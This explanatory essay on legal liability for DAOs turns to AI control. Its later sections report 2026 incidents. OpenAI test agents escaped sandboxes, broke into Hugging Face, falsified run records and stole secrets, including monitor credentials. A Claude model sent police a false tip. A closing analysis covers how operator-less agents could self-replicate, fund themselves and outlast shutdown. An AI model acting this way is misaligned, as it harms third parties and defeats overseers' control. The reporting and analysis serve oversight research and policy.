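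American law generally allows members of the public to make such trades only on a registered exchange, unless the buyer actually receives the commodity within 28 days. The CFTC counts cryptocurrencies as commodities, and bets on bZx renewed automatically every 28 days. bZeroX had not registered. It also did not check its customers' identities, and advertised this as an advantage. By its own account, it had collected about $550,000 in fees by August 2021.

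These contracts could be changed, unlike the Tornado Cash pools. The founders held administrator keys that let them update the code, pause trading and move users' funds. They had paused trading several times after thefts. On 23 August 2021 they handed the keys to a DAO, which renamed itself Ooki DAO that December. Kistner told users on a public call that when regulators asked the founders to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

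The business continued much as before. Token holders discussed proposals on a forum, usually held a non-binding "snapshot" vote, and then voted on the blockchain. The day after the handover, the founders proposed a budget for marketing, operations and legal costs, and the holders approved it. In December the holders voted to use the DAO's treasury to compensate members who had lost money in a theft.

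Ooki DAO was therefore not as ownerless as its founders suggested. Its token holders could have obeyed an order to stop trading, but only by voting to do so.

### The settlement and the dissent

On 22 September 2022, the CFTC settled a case against bZeroX and its founders and sued the Ooki DAO. bZeroX and its founders agreed to pay $250,000 (CFTC, 2022), without admitting or denying the findings. They also agreed to stop taking part in the DAO and to help the CFTC with any lawsuit against it.

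The CFTC held the founders responsible for the period before the handover because they had controlled the company. For the period after it, the agency used a newer argument that the DAO was an unincorporated association. Federal courts define this as a voluntary group without a charter, formed by mutual consent to pursue a common objective. The CFTC argued that anyone who voted Ooki tokens had joined the group, and that partnership law made each member personally liable for its debts because the DAO charged fees and operated for profit.

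Summer Mersinger, one of the agency's commissioners, voted against this. She thought the founders were liable for what their company had done and that a DAO had to obey the law like anyone else, but she objected to making people liable because they had voted in the DAO (Mersinger, 2022, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*).

Mersinger gave the example of two token holders, A and B, in a DAO that holds a single vote on a matter unrelated to trading law. Only A votes. Under the CFTC's definition, A becomes a member who may be personally liable for the DAO's violations, and B does not. The same would be true if A had voted for a proposal to follow the law. She warned that this would discourage people from voting.

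Her other main objection was that the CFTC had no authority for the rule. The Commodity Exchange Act, the law it enforces, sets out three ways to hold one person responsible for another's violation, and belonging to an association is not among them. The agency had based personal liability on two contract disputes and a case about someone who slipped and broke a leg. Those cases were between private parties, and Mersinger doubted that a government agency could use them to impose penalties.

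Mersinger thought the CFTC should have charged the founders with aiding and abetting the DAO. That charge requires a violation, knowledge of the wrongdoing and intentional help. The founders had set up the DAO to run the same program, publicly explained why, and continued to promote it.

Mersinger's approach would have produced the same result for Bean and Kistner while sparing people who had only voted. It would be less useful against a DAO whose leaders nobody can identify, because it requires evidence about a particular person. But the CFTC could still sue such a DAO as an entity, which she did not oppose.

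### Court papers in a chat box

A lawsuit cannot go ahead until the plaintiff has served the defendant, which means delivering the court papers in a way the law accepts. Ooki DAO had no office or named officer to receive them, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on the site's discussion forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this on 3 October, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update*.

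Four outside groups then asked to file friend-of-the-court briefs, in which people who are not parties to a case offer the judge their arguments. They were the DeFi Education Fund, a community of lawyers and programmers called LeXpunK, and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Nobody had appeared for the DAO, so Orrick treated their briefs as requests to reconsider his decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) sets out their main objections:

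- A DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet.
- Its token holders do not form an association, because they vote at different times and for different things.
- A message in a chat box might not reach the people who vote. The CFTC should have identified some of them and served them individually.
- The CFTC had designed the case to end in a default judgment, with no defendant in court to contest it.

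At a hearing on 7 December, Orrick learned from the CFTC that Bean and Kistner held Ooki tokens. In his *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022), he pointed out that neither the complaint nor the request to use the chat box had mentioned their holdings. He thought the DAO clearly knew about the lawsuit, but he wanted it to have the best notice practicable, so he ordered the CFTC to serve both men.

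The CFTC did so promptly. However, it had already barred the founders from taking part in the DAO, so they could pass on the news but no longer vote on a response. Their lawyer also accepted the papers only on their behalf as individuals.

On 20 December Orrick ruled that service was complete. Federal courts in the region had allowed service by email since at least 2002, and the DAO had made the chat box and forum its public means of contact. There was also good evidence that the message had arrived, since forum users discussed the lawsuit, the DAO's Twitter account commented on it, and token holders held a snapshot vote on how to respond.

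### Why the token holders counted as a group

Orrick rejected the comparison with the internet because of the administrator keys. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX over how it used the keys to run the program, so it could sue the DAO that now held them. This reasoning would be hard to apply to immutable contracts, because nobody holds keys to them.

California defines an unincorporated association as two or more people joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Orrick found mutual consent because people had chosen to hold a token that gave them a vote, and could sell it or give it away if they did not want that vote. Someone who voted against a proposal and lost still took part in governing the DAO.

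Andreessen Horowitz argued that Ooki DAO was not an association because it lacked a lawful purpose. California courts had ruled that street gangs were not associations for that reason, and the CFTC was accusing the DAO of breaking the law. Orrick replied that running a commodity exchange is legal for anyone who follows the rules, so the DAO's purpose could be lawful even if it had pursued that purpose illegally.

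California courts also ask whether fairness requires them to recognise a group as a legal entity. Orrick thought it did, because the program was allegedly violating federal law and "someone must be responsible".

Orrick had a broader view of who belonged to the DAO than the CFTC (2022), whose complaint had described it as the token holders who vote. He thought holders who didn't vote seemed to belong too, because he had seen no reason to hold a token other than to belong. The outside groups had not suggested one, though an obvious reason is that the price might rise.

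On this view, both A and B in Mersinger's example would be members. That removes the unfairness between them, but it makes B a member merely for buying a token. Orrick, however, was deciding who made up the defendant, not who would have to pay.

### The default judgment

The DAO never responded to the lawsuit. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* reports that this may be because anyone who appeared in court for the DAO might have established a legal connection to it. If members feared personal liability, they had a reason to let the DAO lose.

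When a defendant does not appear, a court generally accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and decides whether they amount to a violation. On 8 June 2023, in *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Orrick found that the DAO had committed three violations by offering leveraged trades outside a registered exchange, acting as an unregistered broker and failing to check its customers' identities. The law allowed a penalty of $214,514 for each violation, or $643,542 in total. With the founders' settlement, the penalties came to about $894,000, well above the fees bZeroX said it had collected.

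Although the CFTC sued the DAO, its case relied partly on what the founders had done. Orrick had asked for more evidence that the DAO had enough connection with the United States for him to hear the case. The CFTC showed that while they were in the United States, Kistner had acted for the DAO and Bean had advertised its program on Twitter.

Orrick also cited the founders' settlement as a reason to think nobody would seriously dispute the facts. He wrote that they had "admitted" running the platform unlawfully, but they had settled without admitting or denying the findings, though they agreed that the CFTC could treat those findings as true in other cases it brought. If the founders had been anonymous, the agency would have had weaker evidence on several points.

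The *Judgment* (2023) permanently barred the DAO from trading on registered exchanges and from registering with the CFTC. It also ordered the DAO to remove every web page on which it offered leveraged trades in the United States. Any company that provided web hosting or domain registration for the DAO in the United States had to do the same once it learned of the order. These companies also had to preserve records about ooki.com and any nearly identical site, and tell the CFTC about other sites run for the DAO.

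The four outside groups opposed the order about the website because a default judgment may not go beyond what the complaint asked for, and the CFTC had not specifically asked for the site's removal. Orrick replied that the complaint made clear how important the site was to public use of the program, and that closing it "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect".

### What the judgment could and could not do

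*Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023), issued the next day, called the result a "sweeping victory". The order about the website was the easiest part to enforce, because a hosting company can remove a page without the DAO's help. The rest depended on the token holders, because only they could vote to pause trading or pay the penalty out of the treasury. If they refused, the CFTC could not imprison the DAO.

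It is unclear whether the DAO ever paid or the holders voted to stop trading. Closing ooki.com would not have stopped the contracts on Ethereum, and the order did not cover web hosts outside the United States.

The CFTC could in principle have tried to collect from individual members. Under the theory in the founders' settlement, someone who had voted $50 worth of tokens might owe the whole $643,542. But the agency had sued the DAO as an entity and named no token holders, so Orrick did not have to decide whether that theory was right.

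The judgment is also weak as a precedent. In December 2022 Orrick said that his ruling on service did not settle whether the Commodity Exchange Act applied to the DAO, and he left that question until the DAO could argue its side. It never did, and the following June he answered the question mainly by referring back to his December reasoning. He declined to adopt the detailed "findings of fact" that the CFTC had drafted.

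The case was partly contested, because the outside groups argued about the law in writing and at two hearings, and disputed whether token holders really controlled the program. But unlike a defendant, they had no right to question witnesses or appeal. Rulings by federal trial judges also do not bind other judges, so the next court to consider a DAO can disagree with Orrick.

Gray (2023) noted in *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO, With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* that Ooki was the only DAO the CFTC had sued. The agency's next cases over similar software were against companies, which are much easier to find and serve. In September 2023 it acted against Opyn, Deridex and ZeroEx, and Mersinger (2023) again dissented in all three cases. A year later it settled with Uniswap Labs, which developed the Uniswap exchange. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding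 Settlement with Uniswap Labs* (2024), she said she had hoped the agency would instead explain how such software could comply with rules written for traditional exchanges.

In April 2025 the CFTC's acting chair, Caroline Pham, told staff to follow the Justice Department's new policy of not regulating digital assets through prosecutions. Her instruction made another case like Ooki less likely, at least for a time, but it did not change the law or prevent private lawsuits.

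### Sarcuni and Samuels: suing the members

Private plaintiffs have gone further than the CFTC by suing people and companies as alleged partners in a DAO. In November 2021 a hacker tricked a bZx developer into giving up access to the program and stole about $55 million. Christian Sarcuni and other users, who said they lost about $1.7 million in total, sued the DAO, its founders and some of its investors for failing to protect users' money.

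In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego allowed the main claim to proceed. He held that the users had alleged enough to treat the DAO as a general partnership, in which every partner can be liable for all the debts. The law firm Proskauer said the decision was prompting DAOs to rethink whether to form a company.

The second case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, concerned a much larger business. Lido pools users' Ether and stakes it, locking it up to help validate Ethereum transactions in return for rewards. Andrew Samuels, who had bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, argued that they were securities, like shares, and that Lido should have registered them before the public could buy them.

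Lido's token holders wanted to avoid a default judgment like the one against Ooki. Under a proposal published by Goverland, a site for following DAO votes, they would spend 200,000 DAI on a legal defence. A company called Dolphin CL would ask the court to dismiss the case without conceding that Lido was a legal person. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* reports that Dolphin appeared in court and prevented a default judgment.

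Dolphin did not get *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO* dismissed. In November 2024, Chhabria (2024) ruled that Samuels could sue Lido as a general partnership. Under California law, people who run a business for profit as co-owners are partners "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Samuels had alleged that Lido's founders set it up to keep a percentage of the staking rewards, which would eventually go to them and other token holders. If that was true, they did not need a partnership agreement to be partners.

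Samuels had also sued four investment firms as partners in Lido. Chhabria let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly continue because Samuels had alleged that they took part in running Lido. He dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because Samuels had alleged little more than that it had invested. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) warned that the order could give venture capital firms a new reason for concern. Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had earlier told Orrick that Ooki DAO was not an association anyone could sue.

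DL News reported that Miles Jennings, the top lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency business, said the ruling meant that even posting in a DAO's forum could make someone liable for what other members did. The dismissal of Robot Ventures suggests that reading is too broad. Chhabria seems to have looked for whether a defendant had a real part in running the business, and his ruling concerned large investors rather than people who comment on a forum.

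The consequences for ordinary voters are less clear. Goldman notes in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that if buying a token makes someone a partner, a person who buys from an earlier holder could take on "potentially limitless exposure" for problems that began before the purchase. Goldman also cautions that Samuels' case could still fail. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, as Orrick did in the Ooki case, so neither Sarcuni nor Samuels had yet had to prove that a partnership existed.

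In September 2025 the court in the Samuels case refused to send the dispute to private arbitration because the request came only after months of litigation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled similarly in October in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy*, a case about tokens of the lending service Compound. Both decisions, described in Duane Morris (2025), keep the disputes in open court, where a judge or jury may eventually decide whether token holders are partners.

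### Giving a DAO a legal form

The usual remedy is a "wrapper", a legal entity that acts for the DAO and limits its members' liability. *What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO* (Hoppe, November 2026) still recommended a wrapper, because courts often treat a DAO without one as a general partnership. Some DAOs use an ordinary company or a foundation, but these normally need directors or managers, which many DAOs were set up to avoid.

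Wyoming created a legal form without that requirement. Since July 2024, a DAO with at least 100 members has been able to become a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. A DUNA is legally separate from its members and can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and appoint an agent to receive court papers. Members are not liable for its debts just because they belong to it or vote. A DUNA can run a business and pay people for their work, but it cannot distribute profits to members as dividends. In September 2025, holders of Uniswap's token voted to set one up.

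If Ooki DAO had been a DUNA with an agent for receiving legal papers, the CFTC could have served that agent instead of using the chat box. Members could have voted to hire a lawyer without worrying that voting made them partners. That would probably have made a default less likely, and a court might have heard both sides.

In return, claimants can normally collect only from the DAO's own assets, which may not cover a theft like the one in Sarcuni's case. They can still sue someone who personally did wrong, but not an investor who was only a member.

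The 100-member minimum does not ensure that power is widely shared either. A DAO controlled by a few large holders could qualify if it also had enough small ones, and the law would then protect large and small holders alike from liability as members.

Registration is also voluntary. Bean and Kistner wanted to be able to tell regulators that there was nothing they could do, and people with that aim have little reason to give a court someone to contact. The threat of partnership liability may persuade large investors to insist on a legal wrapper, because they can be identified and have money to lose, but it will have less effect on anonymous voters.

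A legal wrapper also doesn't enable a DAO to change or stop immutable contracts, so a DUNA that relied on such contracts could pay a fine but could not obey an order to shut them down.

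## AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026 and the companies that stopped them

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other people's computers without permission during tests. These agents had owners. The companies controlled the models and the computers they ran on, so they could stop an agent without a warrant or anyone's consent, unlike the police who removed Emotet. But they often did not know an agent needed stopping. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with a break-in at another company, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent the police a false murder tip.

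### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code called a flag. One was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

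Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. They came to use it as a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the messages and the agents' written reasoning over six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026),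 summarizing the investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of the board's total while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Agents used words such as HOLD and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, though this did not always work. Some persuaded others that were low on budget to try risky experiments, which could ruin the chance of passing for the agent that ran them but produced results that helped the rest.

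The two reports explain the attack differently. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, so they had little need to steal them. But the agents believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, and they hoped data on Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. The researchers' explanation fits the timing better. As far as they could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat.

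The agents broke into Hugging Face by using login details that its users had left exposed online, together with flaws in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also set up a command channel to control the servers they had broken into, much as a botnet operator would.

### Who noticed and who stopped it

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents.

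| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | Staff found a serious break-in to the shared service, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
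| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which then cut them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research model and related models |

Hugging Face, the victim, ended the intrusion by cutting off access on 13 July. The attack was already fading because many of the agents' runs had ended simultaneously the day before. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but it was not because OpenAI had recognised the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

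An attack on OpenAI's own research systems set off the alert on 19 July. Agents using another unreleased model had found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

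Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is true of July, but the monitoring tool had worked on 27 June, when it raised an alert that staff traced to ExploitGym. Staff saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network, but let the test continue. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand in early July why the message board mattered. Some people at the company therefore had the necessary information well before the attack, but nobody with the authority to stop the test did so.

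Some agents' attempts to alter records could make such activity harder to recognise in future. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of what it had run. These were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both findings could be correct if the monitors use different records from the transcripts the researchers received.

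The researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, which were outside the agreed scope. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free computing credits and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### The tip that nobody knew about

Anthropic's cases did less damage but took longer to find. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models broke into real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about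 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and said it had notified all of those agencies.

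In the best-known case, Anthropic asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip from an imaginary witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms.

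Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic could have prevented the tip with better instructions or by blocking the submission. A faster way to stop the model would not have helped, because submitting a form takes seconds. Once the model had sent the tip, the only remedy was to tell the police, and Anthropic could not do that until it found out.

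### What the companies changed

Both companies have since tried to detect problems sooner and to keep agents away from outside systems.

OpenAI's monitors now examine agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Under its plan, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The test on 27 June continued because nobody thought it had to stop, whereas the new rule would have made doubt a reason to pause it.

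OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since Wijk and colleagues found agents acknowledging in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI designed this monitoring after learning what the attack looked like, so its estimate does not show how well the monitoring would detect a different attack.

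In August OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. That was two months after the Hugging Face incident, so the first repairs had not fully solved the containment problem.

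In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. In July, OpenAI began stopping the test about 205 hours after the first successful exploit against Hugging Face, and about 199 of those hours passed before the alert. Stopping the test instantly at the alert would have saved less than six hours, or 3% of the total, but it would have prevented the theft of the 956 secrets.

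Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. Without waiting for a human order, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic blocking is better suited than human orders to actions that take seconds, but it can still miss behaviour it was not built to recognise. For example, a model that is supposed to be online could submit a form without escaping a test or gaining unexpected access.

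Anthropic has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". If the isolation holds, this protects other people's websites even when nobody spots a bad action in time, but OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no direct internet access either. Testing without the internet also reveals less about how an agent will behave once customers connect it to real websites.

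### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

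Ooki DAO's founders had hoped to tell regulators that nobody could comply. California Attorney General Rob Bonta rejects any similar argument about AI agents. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." OpenAI can appear in court, pay a judgment and obey an order, so liability is a much stronger tool against it than it was against the DAO.

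The state says the attack was foreseeable. The record of May and June supports this, as does OpenAI's decision to restart the tests two days after finding a serious break-in to the shared service. In OpenAI's favour, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and the company had blocked the earlier route. Testing a model without its usual safeguards is also reasonable, because safeguards may hide what it can do, but it makes the sandbox and the monitoring more important. OpenAI later found in experiments that its normal product instructions and controls could cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the level in the test setup.

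OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge every major AI developer has identified. Anthropic's incidents support that claim, although they do not show that OpenAI took enough care. OpenAI also says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta disputes that last point. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

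The suit could make companies less open, because a company that expects its disclosures to appear in a complaint has a reason to publish less. Much of the public evidence about OpenAI's mistakes comes from its own report and from the investigators it invited in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their editing decisions.

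### Duties to report

Laws that require companies to report incidents reduce this problem, because a company cannot lawfully stay silent to avoid a suit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

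These laws may not cover incidents like those of 2026. As signed in 2025, SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in at Hugging Face qualifies, since it injured nobody, and the false police tip almost certainly does not.

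The deadlines also start when a company discovers an incident, not when it happens. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after connecting it with its agents, sooner than either law requires. If the police tip had counted, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's deadline and missed New York's, but neither deadline would have applied to the 72 days before Anthropic found the incident.

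## AI agents without an operator: which levers would still reach them

A self-sustaining agent is an AI agent that earns money, pays for its own computing and could keep running without an operator. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case of one that has outlasted its operator. If one appeared, a court would have no company like OpenAI to give orders to. But the agent would still need a model, a computer and money every day, and the businesses that supply them could cut it off. The main doubts are whether those businesses would recognise the agent, and whether it could find new suppliers faster than the old ones dropped it.

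### What would make an agent self-sustaining

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four properties of such a system. It works without a human watching in real time. It obtains and spends enough money to stay running. It can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single company can easily shut it down. And it changes its methods when conditions change. They arrange these into four levels:

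| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with tools, at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor switches it off |
| 2 | Pay its own costs | Its host shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3 | Start copies of itself with other hosts | Hosts remove copies faster than it starts them |
| 4 | Change its own methods and code | No single organisation can stop it |

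An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income over some period, such as a week, is at least equal to its costs:

income ≥ model + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Level 3 depends on whether hosts remove copies faster than the agent makes them. Suppose an agent has ten copies and starts two more each week, while hosts remove three. The last copy disappears after ten weeks. If hosts remove only one a week, the number keeps growing.

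This test may overstate how safe the agent is from removal, because it treats removals as separate events. If all ten copies buy access to a model through one account, the supplier can stop them all at once by closing that account. The defenders who took down Glassworm acted against four channels at the same time for a similar reason.

Qu and colleagues consider self-sustaining agents "a near-term possibility" but list four barriers. Most tests of whether agents can earn money use single, isolated tasks, so they are weak evidence of how agents would do over months of continuous trading. Online platforms ban automated accounts or ask for proof of identity. People can trick an agent into sending them its money by hiding instructions in text it reads. An agent that keeps revising its methods may abandon working ones after a bad week.

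### What people have built so far

Agents with their own wallets already exist, but the public examples have known owners. Andy Ayrey created one of the earliest, Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. According to Qu and colleagues, most agents of this type depend on a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes).

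*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a wallet lets an agent pay for things without human approval, but that whoever runs the agent's model or servers can still turn it off.

The most careful public attempt at a self-supporting agent earned very little. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. They gave each agent a fixed monthly budget and organised it around its own survival instead of an assigned task. The agents' first outside income was $5, around day 85.

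The agents also relied on the researchers to create their accounts, repair failures and add software they asked for. Websites blocked several of the agents' attempts to make money, and readers largely ignored their posts. Early on, one agent used up most of its daily budget because its software woke it every five minutes through the night, at a few cents each time.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes another attempt, in which an AI has 60 days to turn $100 into $10,000 of revenue. A human opened the accounts and supplied a prepaid card. After two days the business had earned nothing, and the AI had found a similar business whose site still showed no revenue after about 200 days. Running Unattended sells a $39 guide to running such an agent, so its account is partly an advertisement, although the results it reports are unflattering.

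Some agents have done better. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a running cost of roughly $1 an hour for one recent model, MiniMax-M2.5. At that rate, a week of continuous running would cost about $168, which the blog's earnings would have covered. But the money came through a publishing platform, which could have stopped paying.

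An agent might also take money instead of earning it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 an OpenAI research model used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission to pay the fees for testing a trading app. The tokens were for a test network and had little real value, and the agent had an owner.

An agent that nobody runs is still a prediction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one might arise by accident, if copies that a company believes it has shut down keep running without oversight. In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), AI agents broke into other computers and copied themselves onto them. These results make the prediction more credible, but a copy would also have to stay unnoticed or pay its bills, and short tests don't measure whether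 it could do either.

### What an agent needs and who can withdraw it

| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The company that sells access to it | Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded |
| Computing | Cloud companies and other hosts | They must work out which customer is the agent, and another host may accept it |
| Money | Stablecoin issuers and exchanges | Nobody can freeze Ether or bitcoin in a wallet the agent controls |
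| Accounts | Marketplaces, email providers, social networks | Blocking agents also blocks those that work for legitimate customers |

An agent that uses a model such as Claude or GPT depends on the company that owns the model, because these companies do not publish their strongest models' parameters. The company can refuse to serve the agent wherever it is running.

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has no such owner. An agent could rent access from any company that offers the model, or run the model on a rented machine. How many machines would be suitable depends mainly on memory, since the computer has to hold all the model's parameters:

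memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, more than enough to hold them. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes, so holding the model would take 16 cards. Some expensive desktop computers can also hold it but run it more slowly. MiniMax-M2.5 has about 230 billion parameters, which take up 115 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on a single H200.

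Models of this size therefore need professional hardware or an unusually powerful computer. The routers and cameras in the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets could not run one. Most suitable machines belong to cloud companies, large businesses and universities, which authorities can identify and contact. But the machines are spread over many countries, and there will be more of them as hardware improves and smaller models become more capable.

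The program that directs an agent is much smaller than the agent's model, so it can run on a cheap server and send requests to a model elsewhere. An agent set up this way depends on both the server host and the model provider, and losing either would interrupt it.

### How long an agent would last without income

If its host closes its account, an agent with one copy stops immediately. Cutting off its money takes longer, and how much longer depends on its savings:

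days left = savings ÷ (daily costs − daily income)

Suppose an agent pays $24 a day for its model, based on the $1 an hour that Qu and colleagues cite. The other figures are assumptions: the agent spends $6 a day on hosting, tools and fees, earns $35 a day, and starts with $600 in savings. Before anyone intervenes, its savings grow by $5 a day.

| What happens | Daily loss | Days until the money runs out |
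|---|---|---|
| All income stops | $30 | 20 |
| Income falls by half | $12.50 | 48 |
| All income stops and a stablecoin issuer freezes $480 of the savings | $30 | 4 |
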